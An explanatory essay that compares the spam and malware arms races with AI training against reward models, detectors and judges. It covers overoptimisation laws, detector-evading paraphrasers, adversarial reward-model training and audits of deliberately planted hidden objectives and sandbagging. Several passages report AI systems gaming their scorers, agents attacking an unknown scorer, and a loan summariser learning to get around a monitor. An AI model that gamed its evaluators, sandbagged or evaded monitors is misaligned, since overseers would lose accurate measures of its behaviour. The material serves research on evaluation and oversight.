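Both sides of the formula average over summaries that the policy generates. The policy's gradient, on the right, gives the direction in which to move θ to make summary y more likely. The evaluator contributes only r(x, y), a number that sets how far to move. The formula doesn't use the gradient of r, so it works equally well whether the scores come from a neural network, a compiled program or a teacher.

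Developers usually subtract an average from the marks, which makes the updates steadier without changing their direction on average. For the four summaries that earned 4, 6, 7 and 9, the multipliers become −2.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +2.5. The update makes everything about the highest-marked summary more likely, including its opening sentence, its length and any invented figure. If the invented figure was the reason for the high mark, the +2.5 alone doesn't show this, and the connection appears only in the averages over many rounds.

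A generator can have access to its evaluator's gradients during training, but this is a special case. In a generative adversarial network that makes images, the generator's output feeds directly into the discriminator, so the training procedure can compute how each pixel should change to look more real. A text generator has to choose each word, and gradients can't pass directly back through that choice.

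### Cheap, dense and reliable feedback

A generator can learn to evade a detector from its scores alone. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* that a text generator tuned on one detector's scores can evade that detector and, in part, others.

A policy gets more feedback than a spammer and gets it more easily. At the delivery rate in Graham-Cumming's test without feedback, 10,000 messages would produce about four deliveries and 9,996 identical failures. Because the result is almost always the same, each one carries only about 0.005 bits of information, or about 51 bits for all 10,000. A mark from 1 to 10 carries 3.3 bits if all ten marks are equally likely, so sixteen marks would contain as much information as the spammer's 10,000 results. Real judges tend to bunch their marks, which reduces the information in each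 one, but a mark probably still carries more than a delivery result.

Verdicts can also be informative. A model learning to write code may receive only a pass or a fail from each set of tests, but each result carries close to a full bit of information if the tasks are at a difficulty where the model passes about half the time.

A policy in training can also query its evaluator repeatedly without being blocked. An attacker who probes a commercial service at scale may be, and Apruzzese and colleagues describe a spam-detection system at Facebook whose outer layers exist largely to stop such attempts. The system also combines the results of several layers and delays its response, so a spammer who fails can't easily tell which message or feature led to the detection. In training, each score comes back promptly and is tied to a known output. An AI judge may give the same summary a 6 once and an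 8 another time, but such errors average out over thousands of rounds, while a consistent preference for figures does not.

A policy has more access to its evaluator than a spammer has to a spam filter, but less than the attacker has in research on image classifiers. Forecasts based on spam will therefore tend to underestimate how quickly training finds an evaluator's weaknesses, and those based on the image research will tend to overestimate it.

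### Whether to keep the evaluator secret

Security engineers have long held that a defense should remain secure even if its opponents learn how it works. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out a version of this rule in 1883. In its modern form, the only thing that must stay hidden is a small secret, such as a key, which the defender can replace if it leaks.

The Gmail study supports both the rule and the exception. Keeping the parameters private gave little protection against a determined attacker, who could train substitutes. Hiding which parts of a file the model read also gave little protection, because an attacker could send test files to narrow down the possibilities. A key gave much better protection because it has too many possible values to find this way, although the researchers expect that an attacker with full access to the system, or enough queries, would still succeed.

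Hiding gradients from an attacker has an even worse record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Some appeared strong only because they made gradients hard to use, but the errors remained, and the researchers got past seven of the nine. SC Media similarly concludes that a company can't assume an AI tool is safe just because its code is closed.

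The rule applies more strongly to in-house training than to spam. Hiding a judge's instructions or parameters from the policy achieves very little, because the policy-gradient formula doesn't use them. The judge's scores reveal its weaknesses, and the developer can't withhold them because the policy has no other way to learn. An email provider, by contrast, can cut off a spammer's feedback with little harm to anyone else. Coarser feedback, such as pass or fail instead of a score, would slow the discovery of the judge's weaknesses, but it would also slow the learning of good summaries.

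Keeping the scorer secret may even backfire with models that can reason about how they will be scored. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents attacked partly because they didn't know how the scorer worked. That is a reason not to rely on secrecy to keep such models from trying to cheat. A single incident doesn't establish that openness would have been safer, though, since a full description of the scorer might have made cheating easier.

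A secret evaluator is still useful when its results don't reach the generator. Developers testing their own generator can use a held-out evaluator. Against outsiders, they can limit queries, delay verdicts and show a verdict instead of a score, so that each attempt reveals less. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defenses which work only against attackers with limited knowledge are worth having, because such attackers are more common. A magazine that screens submissions for AI-written text could reasonably keep its detector private for this reason, but it would lose much of the benefit if it told every rejected author their story's score.

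## Speed, number of attempts and whether repeated rounds make progress

Feedback helps a generator more if it can collect a lot of it before the evaluator changes. Comparisons between spam and AI training often treat this as a matter of speed, but "speed" covers three quantities that can vary separately:

- Time per round is how long one side takes to respond to the other's latest change.
- Attempts per round is how many different outputs the generator's side tries before the evaluator changes.
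- Total optimisation is how far selection by one unchanged evaluator has moved the generator from its starting point.

If a spammer sends ten million copies of one message and the filter changes an hour later, the round is short, but the spammer has made only one attempt.

### The tempo of the spam contest

In the 2000s, both sides of the spam contest could respond within hours or days. Groups that compiled blacklists of spam-sending internet addresses mostly updated them hourly, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address within the hour, then switched to another. Microsoft could train a new filter from scratch on more than a million messages in about an hour. But when Hotmail introduced techniques that had worked well on a broad range of past email, spammers adapted within a week. *The War Against Spam*, an account of Google's defenses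 by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes dedicated campaigns, such as a phishing attack on one bank's customers, in which the source and content of the spam could change hourly.

Other defenders were much slower. SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, relies partly on hand-written rules that each look for a particular trick. Its main releases between 2002 and 2009 were nine months to more than two years apart.

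Language models make it easy to write variants of a message or a program, but malware toolkits had already made variants easy to produce, so this ability alone may not have shortened the cycle of attack and defense. AI assistance would shorten it if it helped attackers find new kinds of tricks sooner or tune old ones faster.

The contest over AI-written text provides some evidence of AI-assisted evasion. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) examined 19 tools that paraphrase text, most of them sold as a way to get AI writing past detectors. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 99.7% of AI-written academic texts before rewriting and 60% afterwards, with its threshold set to flag 5% of human texts. The researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells a rival detector, and reported that it caught 98% of the rewritten texts. These figures compare detectors at one moment and don't measure how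 long either side took to respond, so they are weak evidence that rounds have become shorter, and even weaker evidence of this for malware.

### Old filters on new spam

Rapid change is not necessarily progress. Spammers who only rotate among tricks send new messages that are different but no harder to catch. Spammers would be making absolute progress if their newest messages were harder to catch than their old ones, even for filters trained on recent mail.

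In a US-supported series of trials, researchers ran old and new machine-learning filters on old and new email. The filters performed about equally well on both. The researchers had also seen filters trained on recent spam do much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. They concluded that spam changed quickly, but left open whether it was becoming harder to catch or whether spammers were only switching between tricks.

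Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran a larger test in 2010, described in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. They applied six releases of SpamAssassin to 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. The rules introduced in each release except the newest matched less and less spam after that release came out. The January 2007 release, for example, was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

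Invalid Outlook message identifiers appeared in 23% of spam before SpamAssassin began checking for them and in 1% afterwards, but illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after detection. Some spammers never updated, and about 41% of the messages belonged to a group that even the 2002 release caught more than half the time.

By 2010, the share of spam best detected by the 2007 filter release had begun to rise again. Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers may have rotated back to an older tactic after noticing that the 2009 release was poor at catching it. They warn that a filter designed around the latest spam may let old spam through, and propose combining old filters with new ones.

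The study is better evidence about which tricks spammers used than about what reached inboxes. The messages came from spam traps (addresses set up to attract spam), and the researchers had to switch off checks such as blacklists because past versions weren't available. Still, both sets of tests fit a rotation of tricks better than steady progress. Defenders had to keep updating because the mix of tricks kept changing, whether or not spammers were improving.

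### Four million attempts in one round

In-house training has a different combination of the three quantities. Suppose the developer of the summariser uses 512 reports for each update, the policy writes eight summaries of each report, and the run lasts 1,000 updates. The judge then marks

1,000 × 512 × 8 = 4,096,000

summaries without changing. If each update takes two minutes, the run lasts about 33 hours. That's longer than the hour between blacklist updates and shorter than the week in which spammers adapted to Hotmail's new techniques, so elapsed time alone would suggest that training is much like spam.

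The judge has been through a single round of 4.1 million attempts, most of them different from one another and each scored individually. A spam campaign may send more messages than this, but most are copies or slight variations, and the spammer learns what happened to few of them. The policy has updated 1,000 times, with each update building on the last.

How far the judge's marks have changed the policy is a better guide to the danger than the number of attempts. A developer could collect four million marks and barely change the policy, and the judge's errors would then have done little harm. Researchers have directly measured how far policies move.

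### The overoptimisation laws of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a policy is optimised harder against a fixed reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model to label pairs of outputs instead, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model and used the large one to measure the "true" reward.

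They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, as in the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 summaries. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The true reward, measured from the starting policy's average, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

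R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the method and the reward model. They are unrelated to the earlier uses of those letters. Roughly, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β measures how quickly the reward model becomes misleading as the outputs move away from those it was trained on.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd, so true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. In both cases, the reward model's score can keep rising after the true reward starts to fall.

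For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. At n = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62, so d ≈ 1.90. The last column of the table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2, to show the shape of the curve.

| Outputs to choose from | KL divergence | d | True reward if α = 1, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
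| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these constants, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 outputs. Choosing from 60,000 outputs gives a slightly worse result than choosing from 100. The researchers chose the real formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they used it to predict results up to n = 60,000.

Best-of-n sampling moves away from the starting policy slowly, because doubling n adds at most 0.69 to the KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Doubling the steps therefore about doubled d, the square root of the divergence. Values of d aren't directly comparable between the two methods, since reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence for the same improvement. A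 developer can use d to compare runs of one method, but not to decide which method has put more pressure on a judge.

The policies in these experiments were versions of GPT-3, so the results are evidence about older systems. Gao and colleagues warned that the laws might fail for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, and since the Hugging Face incident that concern is no longer only hypothetical.

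### Later tests of the laws

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. The paper relied on an AI judge, measuring true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human ones. Even so, the results suggest that overoptimisation doesn't require a separate evaluator for the policy to exploit.

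Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a reward model harder to overoptimise, but they had no clean formula for how much harder. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The log M term arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different outputs, and the reward model has no information about the quality of any others. In the researchers' simplified model, quality is normally distributed and outputs are independent, so a policy can do no better than find the best of those 2M. The expected best of N normal draws rises only as about √(2 log N), so each further improvement takes many times more data.

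They tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of humans, with the number of comparisons (M) ranging from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest reward model, √log M explained 99% of the variation in peak true reward, but log M did almost as well, so the fit doesn't establish the exact formula. M and √M fitted much worse. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 40%.

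The study used best-of-n sampling and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, without training any policies. It also assumed that the developer chooses in advance which outputs to compare. A developer who instead collects new comparisons on the policy's current outputs may get more from the same number of labels.

### Replacing the reward model during a run

Gao and colleagues worked out what their law would imply for such a developer. Suppose a run covers a total distance d, and the developer retrains the reward model on fresh human feedback at equal intervals, so that each of k reward models has to withstand only a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward is

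R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The last term, βd log k, is the benefit of updating. With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.5, a run to d = 6 against a single reward model ends with a true reward of about 0.6, less than half its peak of 1.4. With four reward models, it ends at about 4.8, because training stops using each one before its errors do much damage.

This result was calculated rather than tested experimentally, and Gao and colleagues say it can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. Updating also leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the ordinary tendency to select for errors that happen to raise the score along with real quality. Later reward models may also have a harder task than the first, because the obvious improvements have already been made. But the calculation does show that an update can help even if no reward model is better than the one before, because the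 policy hasn't yet adapted to the new model's errors.

### Equilibrium and cycling

Joint training takes updating to its limit, since both sides change throughout. In a generative adversarial network, the detector, usually called the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image is real. Suppose that real images equal to x occur with density p(x) and generated ones with density q(x), and that the discriminator sees equal numbers of each. Its best estimate is

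D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The discriminator gives a score of 0.75 to an image that is three times as common among real images as among generated ones. The generator gains by producing more of the high-scoring images, which it had been producing too rarely. At equilibrium, each image is equally common in both groups, so the discriminator scores every image 0.5 and can do no better than chance.

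An equilibrium in which the detector can't tell generated content from real content is a success for someone who wants realistic images, but it would be a total failure for an email provider. Spammers have little reason to go that far, though, because a message that matched ordinary mail in every respect would have no sales link. Equilibrium therefore isn't reassuring in itself. If an AI-text generator and detector were trained together without restriction, the detector at equilibrium would be unable to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

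Joint training does not necessarily reach the equilibrium either. The standard demonstration is a game in which one player chooses a number x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. In a simple version of the spam contest, x is how far spammers favour disguise A over disguise B, and y is how far the filter concentrates on A over B. Spammers want the product low because they do badly when the filter concentrates on the disguise they use. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither side favours either disguise.

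If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the new values are

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Both players respond sensibly to each other's current position, but together they spiral outwards, because each step multiplies their squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². With a step size of η = 0.1, they go once around the equilibrium in about 63 steps and end up about 37% farther away. If they take turns instead of moving together, and the steps aren't too large, they follow a bounded loop but still never settle at the equilibrium.

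Guerra and colleagues compared each filter release with spam from every period, which helps distinguish improvement from the continual adaptation visible in the latest round. AI developers could run the same test by saving old versions of the policy and the evaluator, then trying every policy version against every evaluator version. If a new evaluator misses flaws that an old one caught, some of the apparent progress is only a change in which flaws get caught.

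When the players in the game take turns, their average position over many steps approaches the equilibrium, even though their current positions keep circling. A developer can get some of the benefit of this averaging by keeping examples from earlier rounds in the training data, so that the evaluator doesn't have to relearn to recognize an old trick when it returns.

The same difficulty also arises in real systems, though they are far more complicated than a toy game with two numbers and many do train successfully. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, identifies instability as the main challenge in training reward models adversarially. The policy has to optimise against a succession of different reward models, which makes it harder for training to converge.

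### A detector trained with its opponent

In *RADAR*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) trained an AI-text detector jointly with a paraphraser, a model that rewrites AI text to look human. They trained the paraphraser by reinforcement learning, with the detector's output as the reward, and then trained the detector on human text, the original AI text and the paraphraser's latest rewrites. They repeated these steps until the detector stopped improving on separate validation texts, and kept the version that performed best.

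AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a random human text. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. On text paraphrased by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was not used in training, RADAR had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.651 for the best existing detector. On unparaphrased AI text, RADAR scored 0.856, below the best existing detector's 0.904.

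Training against one opponent improved performance against another but made it somewhat worse on the easier task. The detector also finished well above chance, but the researchers chose when to stop training and picked the detector's best version, so this isn't evidence that the contest had a stable end-point favourable to detectors.

RADAR did much worse in Masrour and colleagues' tests on academic writing. At its default threshold, it wrongly flagged about 52% of human texts. With the threshold adjusted to flag only 5% of human texts, it caught about 3% of unmodified AI texts. These results suggest that many rounds against one paraphraser are a poor substitute for training on varied writing. They don't refute the original result, because a competitor ran the tests and the texts came from different sources and newer models.

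Masrour and colleagues tuned a rewriting model against their own detector and left the detector unchanged. The detector still caught 93.2% of the rewritten texts at its default threshold, down from 100%. This is evidence that a detector doesn't always fail as soon as an opponent adapts to it. But the rewriting model had only one round of tuning, and a determined opponent would continue.

### Reward models trained on their own failures

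The closest AI counterpart to updating a spam filter is to find outputs that a reward model overrates and train it to mark them down. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated this by training a separate policy to find answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. Even leading reward models had crude weaknesses, such as giving high scores to answers with no punctuation. Human judges checked samples of the answers found for three such models and confirmed 79% to 100% as real mistakes.

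The researchers then added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the original data as examples to reject, trained a new reward model from scratch, and searched again. They kept the examples from earlier rounds, the precaution that the xy game suggests. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the resulting reward model improved for two to three times as many steps as ordinary policies before getting worse.

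This is probably the best support here for the claim that repeated rounds can make progress, because training a fresh policy tests the reward model separately from the search. But in the experiment with a simulated human, the best true reward improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that it began to decline later. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made results worse, and a third round gained little. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. One search failed after two rounds, but the reward model could still have exploitable errors, because this search misses any answer that both reward models overrate.

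*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combining several kinds of adversarial training. Policies trained with the hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and an AI judge tended to prefer their answers. Strengthening the adversarial training further did not significantly improve the judge's preference for the answers. Staying closer to the starting point is ambiguous evidence, because stopping an ordinary run early would have the same effect. The preference results are more informative, although they too depend on an AI evaluator.

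### Whether to keep updating the detector

The security lesson "keep updating the detector" applies to in-house training, and the overoptimisation laws support it more firmly than the spam record does. True reward falls when a policy trains too long against one reward model, and a new reward model can postpone the fall.

Email providers could reasonably plan in hours and weeks because spammers were always at work, but that timetable doesn't suit AI judges. If no policy trains against a judge for a year, it remains about as reliable for the same starting policy as it was before. A judge introduced yesterday may already be badly misleading after one long training run. Developers should therefore schedule updates by how far the policy has moved since the last one, and check true quality between updates. They should also keep old failures in the training data and test new evaluators against old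 policies, because otherwise a long series of updates may only cycle through the same failures.

This evidence is not enough to support forecasts that updating detectors will produce a stable contest with tolerable losses, as it did for spam. The reward-model experiments that found real progress ran for only about two rounds, and Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes that every update comes with new, correct labels. Retraining a detector only on its own past judgments changes it but adds no new information.

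## Labels from outside the contest

A detector's own verdicts can't show how many bad outputs it missed. Suppose an email filter handles a million messages in a day and quarantines 700,000. Staff who search the quarantine folder can count the legitimate messages in it, but they learn nothing about the 300,000 messages the filter delivered. The filter's records would look the same whether 6,000 or 60,000 of those were spam.

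To count the misses, someone has to label delivered messages without relying on the filter. If recipients check a random 1,000 of them and find 20 spam messages, the provider can estimate that 2% of delivered mail, or about 6,000 messages, is spam. Because the sample is small, the 95% range runs from roughly 3,400 to 8,600. Comparing the filter with a second filter takes less effort, but it works only if the two make different mistakes.

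Outside labels matter for training as well as for counting. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) notes that some malware researchers updated their detectors with labels the detectors had predicted, and that this can make detection worse over time. If a detector labels a malicious file as safe, that file then becomes a training example of a safe file.

### Where security gets its labels

Hotmail asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received as spam or good. This method can produce better labels than the "report spam" button in most email programs, which covers only messages that reached an inbox and annoyed someone enough to click. A provider that chooses the message can also ask about mail that nobody would complain about, including mail that its filter would otherwise have blocked.

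Recipients can usually tell correctly whether a message is spam, because spam is unwanted mail and they know what they want. Some will forget they signed up for a newsletter and call it spam. Spammers could also volunteer to label mail, since they easily obtained Hotmail accounts for testing their messages. But with so many labels a day, scattered mistakes do little harm.

Malware labels take more work, because most computer users can't tell whether a program is malicious. Analysts run suspicious files in isolation and watch what they do, or trace an infection to its source after the damage. Researchers who need labels for thousands of files often rely on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus engines. As *Maat* (2020) explains, VirusTotal reports the engines' verdicts but doesn't decide between them, so researchers make up their own rules, such as calling an Android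 app malicious if at least four engines flag it. A rule can stop working when VirusTotal changes its engines. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) cites evidence that correct labels require several independent engines and that some engines are more erratic than others.

These labels come from detectors other than the one a researcher is testing, so if a new attack gets past every VirusTotal engine, researchers who rely on those engines will label it benign.

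Many labels also arrive late. *Machine Learning (In) Security* gives delays of ten days to more than two years. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015), a detector trained on labels that would have been available at the time caught 72% of malware while wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless programs. With labels collected well afterwards, as was common in published research, measured detection rose to 91%, which overstated how much malware the detector would have caught in practice.

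Late labels can even make frequent updates harmful. *Machine Learning (In) Security* simulated label delays using a collection of Android apps and tested drift detectors, which trigger an update to a malware classifier when the data seem to have changed. Drift detectors helped a lot when labels arrived immediately, but when labels were late, classifiers with drift detectors caught less malware than those without, because the updated classifiers had learned from examples that were already out of date.

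Malware researchers still plan for scarce and unreliable labels. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) tested their detector with 5% to 20% of the samples labelled, and with 10% to 80% of labels deliberately corrupted. An attack that nobody notices never gets a correct label, so measured detection rates leave it out.

A website usually has the answer to its own CAPTCHA, so it can mark responses immediately and with almost no effort. But the CAPTCHA is meant to establish whether the visitor is a person, and a bot that solves it gives the same answer a person would. The site's operators may find out only later, when the new account starts sending spam.

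### AI tasks with and without an outside check

Some AI tasks have a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the output. A computer can run a program against unit tests, which are small tests with known correct results, and a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. A developer can compare a forecast with what later happens. Nothing comparable exists for honesty, research quality or intent.

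| Task | Outside check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Unit tests | Faults that no test covers |
| Mathematics | A formal proof checker | A formal statement that differs from the intended theorem |
| Forecasts | Later outcomes | Bad reasoning that happened to give the right answer |
| Summaries | A reader who compares them with the source | Omissions that the reader overlooks |
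| Research quality | Experts' opinions, which often differ | Flaws that appear only when others build on the work |
| Honesty | Facts that show a statement to be false | Whether the model knew it was false |
| Intent | None that settles the question | Why the model acted as it did |

The checks in the first rows are outside the contest only while the developer does not use them to reward the model. If a developer rewards a model for passing a set of unit tests, those tests become the evaluator, and the developer needs held-out tests to find out whether the code works.

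### Why a full record doesn't settle intent

Developers would like a detector for strategic deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind, defines this as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. To test a detector, developers would need examples they could confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that researchers don't yet have them.

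One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe other applicants in more critical language. It might have been planning to get around the monitor, or it might have picked up a habit of criticising some applicants without representing why. Someone who read every summary could establish that the model was biased, but not which explanation was right.

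Different agents can do the same thing for different reasons, so an act alone does not show intent. Smith and colleagues therefore say that labelling an act as strategic deception requires claims about what the model would have done in other circumstances. An investigator could, for instance, remove the monitor and see whether the summaries change. Even this experiment depends on knowing what the model believes about its situation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard who lies to the President about a security breach, it added descriptions of the guard's posture and expression, which suggests that it was writing fiction rather than trying to fool anyone.

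A model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether it acted intentionally. If an agent writes code with a security hole and notes that the hole will help it escape, most people would call the hole intentional. Without that note, the same code could be an honest mistake. This makes a detector for intent unusually hard to test, because a tester looking for cases the detector misses will try transcripts without such notes, and then nobody can tell whether the detector was wrong to pass them.

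A spammer who disguises the word "free" may fool the filter, but the recipient still sees an unwanted advertisement, so the correct label doesn't change. The same is true of AI misbehavior with concrete consequences. To test whether a monitor can stop an agent from copying protected files, a developer can run the agent in isolation and check whether the files were copied, whatever the agent intended.

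### The call for measurable objectives

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2025) argues more broadly that researchers who study language models no longer have the clear labels they had with image classifiers. In image classifier research, the rules might let an attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and the attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong answer, so anyone could count the successes. An attacker on a language model can usually submit any text and succeeds if the reply is harmful, which is partly a matter of opinion. Automated attacks are also weaker on text, so researchers rely more on people to look for failures.

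Many researchers use AI judges to decide what counts as harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that this can become circular. If a defense blocks every reply its built-in judge labels harmful, and the researcher grades the results with the same judge, the defense will get a perfect score even if the judge misses harmful replies.

Rando and colleagues' argument is about measuring progress. Clear labels don't guarantee progress, since research on image classifiers had them and its defenses still improved little. Rando and colleagues also acknowledge a view that stopping harmful replies may be conceptually simpler than the image problem, because the model only has to avoid a behavior in every context, while a classifier has to recognize every class. This difference could make a defense easier to build, but labeling harm would be just as hard.

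*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar diagnosis and proposes splitting the problem into measurable parts. Existing benchmarks often combine several harms in one score. Some, for example, count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although not every developer trains its models to refuse such requests. A bad score may then reflect a design choice instead of a weakness. The paper recommends testing each harm separately, preferably on open models so that others can repeat the tests.

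In a follow-up, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn's group collected human labels for 6,642 replies to harmful requests. An AI judge had flagged every reply as harmful. Labellers judged whether each reply complied with the request, even if its instructions wouldn't work in practice. This made the task manageable, since, as Rando and colleagues note, non-experts have trouble telling whether dangerous instructions are any good, but it also means the labels measure compliance rather than actual harm.

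By this standard, only 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%, were harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other AI judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Some attacks had apparently succeeded mostly by producing replies that the judge misclassified, which nobody would have known without the human labels.

The coin-flip result probably exaggerates how unreliable these judges are on ordinary text, because one AI judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the test. All four judges also date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. People labelled only flagged replies, so the study can't show how many harmful ones the first judge missed. The researchers considered checking the other replies too expensive.

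### Audits with a planted answer

Researchers who can't label a model's natural motives can plant a hidden behavior and see whether auditors find it, since they then know the right answer.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an audit of this kind that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. One team trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without being told what to look for. Three of them found the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. The result is more encouraging for developers, who have their own training data, than for outside auditors.

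*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by doing worse on a test than one could. A team led from the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless their instructions contained a password. The password supplied the ground truth, because a model that did much better with it must have had the ability all along. The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, in which they were also allowed to train the models, they got two right, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

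Taylor and colleagues warn that one group of auditors and so few models can't support a reliable error rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got more data by using an AI agent as the auditor. They chose 14 behaviors, such as flattery and a secret preference for one country's interests, and planted each in four differently trained models, for a total of 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An AI classifier then checked whether any guess matched the planted behavior.

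The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. These figures can show which tools help, but developers can't use them as detection rates for models whose faults arose naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues say that planted behaviors may be easier to find than faults that emerge more diffusely. The scoring could also be too harsh, because an agent would get no credit for reporting a real flaw that nobody had planted.

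Knowing what a model was trained to do also doesn't establish its intent. Smith and colleagues argue that a model trained to give wrong answers when a trigger appears may be trying to mislead someone, or may simply have learned a response to that trigger.

### Experts as judges of AI research

The nearest thing to ground truth for research quality is the opinion of someone who knows the question well. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers who had submitted two unpublished papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The study gave an AI agent the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

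One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had handled all the engineering, but the graders objected to the choice of data and to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. In other studies, agents beat human experts at automatically scored research tasks, such as speeding up the training of small language models. The contrast suggests that success on such tasks is a poor predictor of success on research that a computer can't check, although two papers are too few to show how large the gap is.

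The agents also used AI reviewers. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft, but it mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected firmly, and an outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. Measuring an evaluator's accuracy requires good examples as well as bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't establish the AI reviewers' accuracy, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

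Expert labels can be inconsistent or biased. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and each time they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The original authors knew the questions better than most reviewers would, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Bias alone probably doesn't explain scores this low, but it could easily change the result in a closer case.

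### Spot checks and the spam button

For the summariser, a developer could largely do without any of this by having people check a random sample of its outputs, much as Hotmail's volunteers checked their mail. A reviewer with the original report can verify the figures in a few minutes, and 1,000 such checks would soon reveal that the AI judge was rewarding invented figures. Complaints from readers would work less well, because a reader who sees only the summary can't tell an invented figure from a real one.

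Showing that failures are very rare takes far more checks. If reviewers examine n random outputs and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand checks without a failure, that limit is 0.3%. To show that fewer than one output in 100,000 is bad, reviewers would need about 300,000 checks without a failure. Hotmail's volunteers supplied that many labels in three days. If each check took an expert a full working day, as a careful reading of a research paper might, 300,000 checks would take one expert about 1,200 years.

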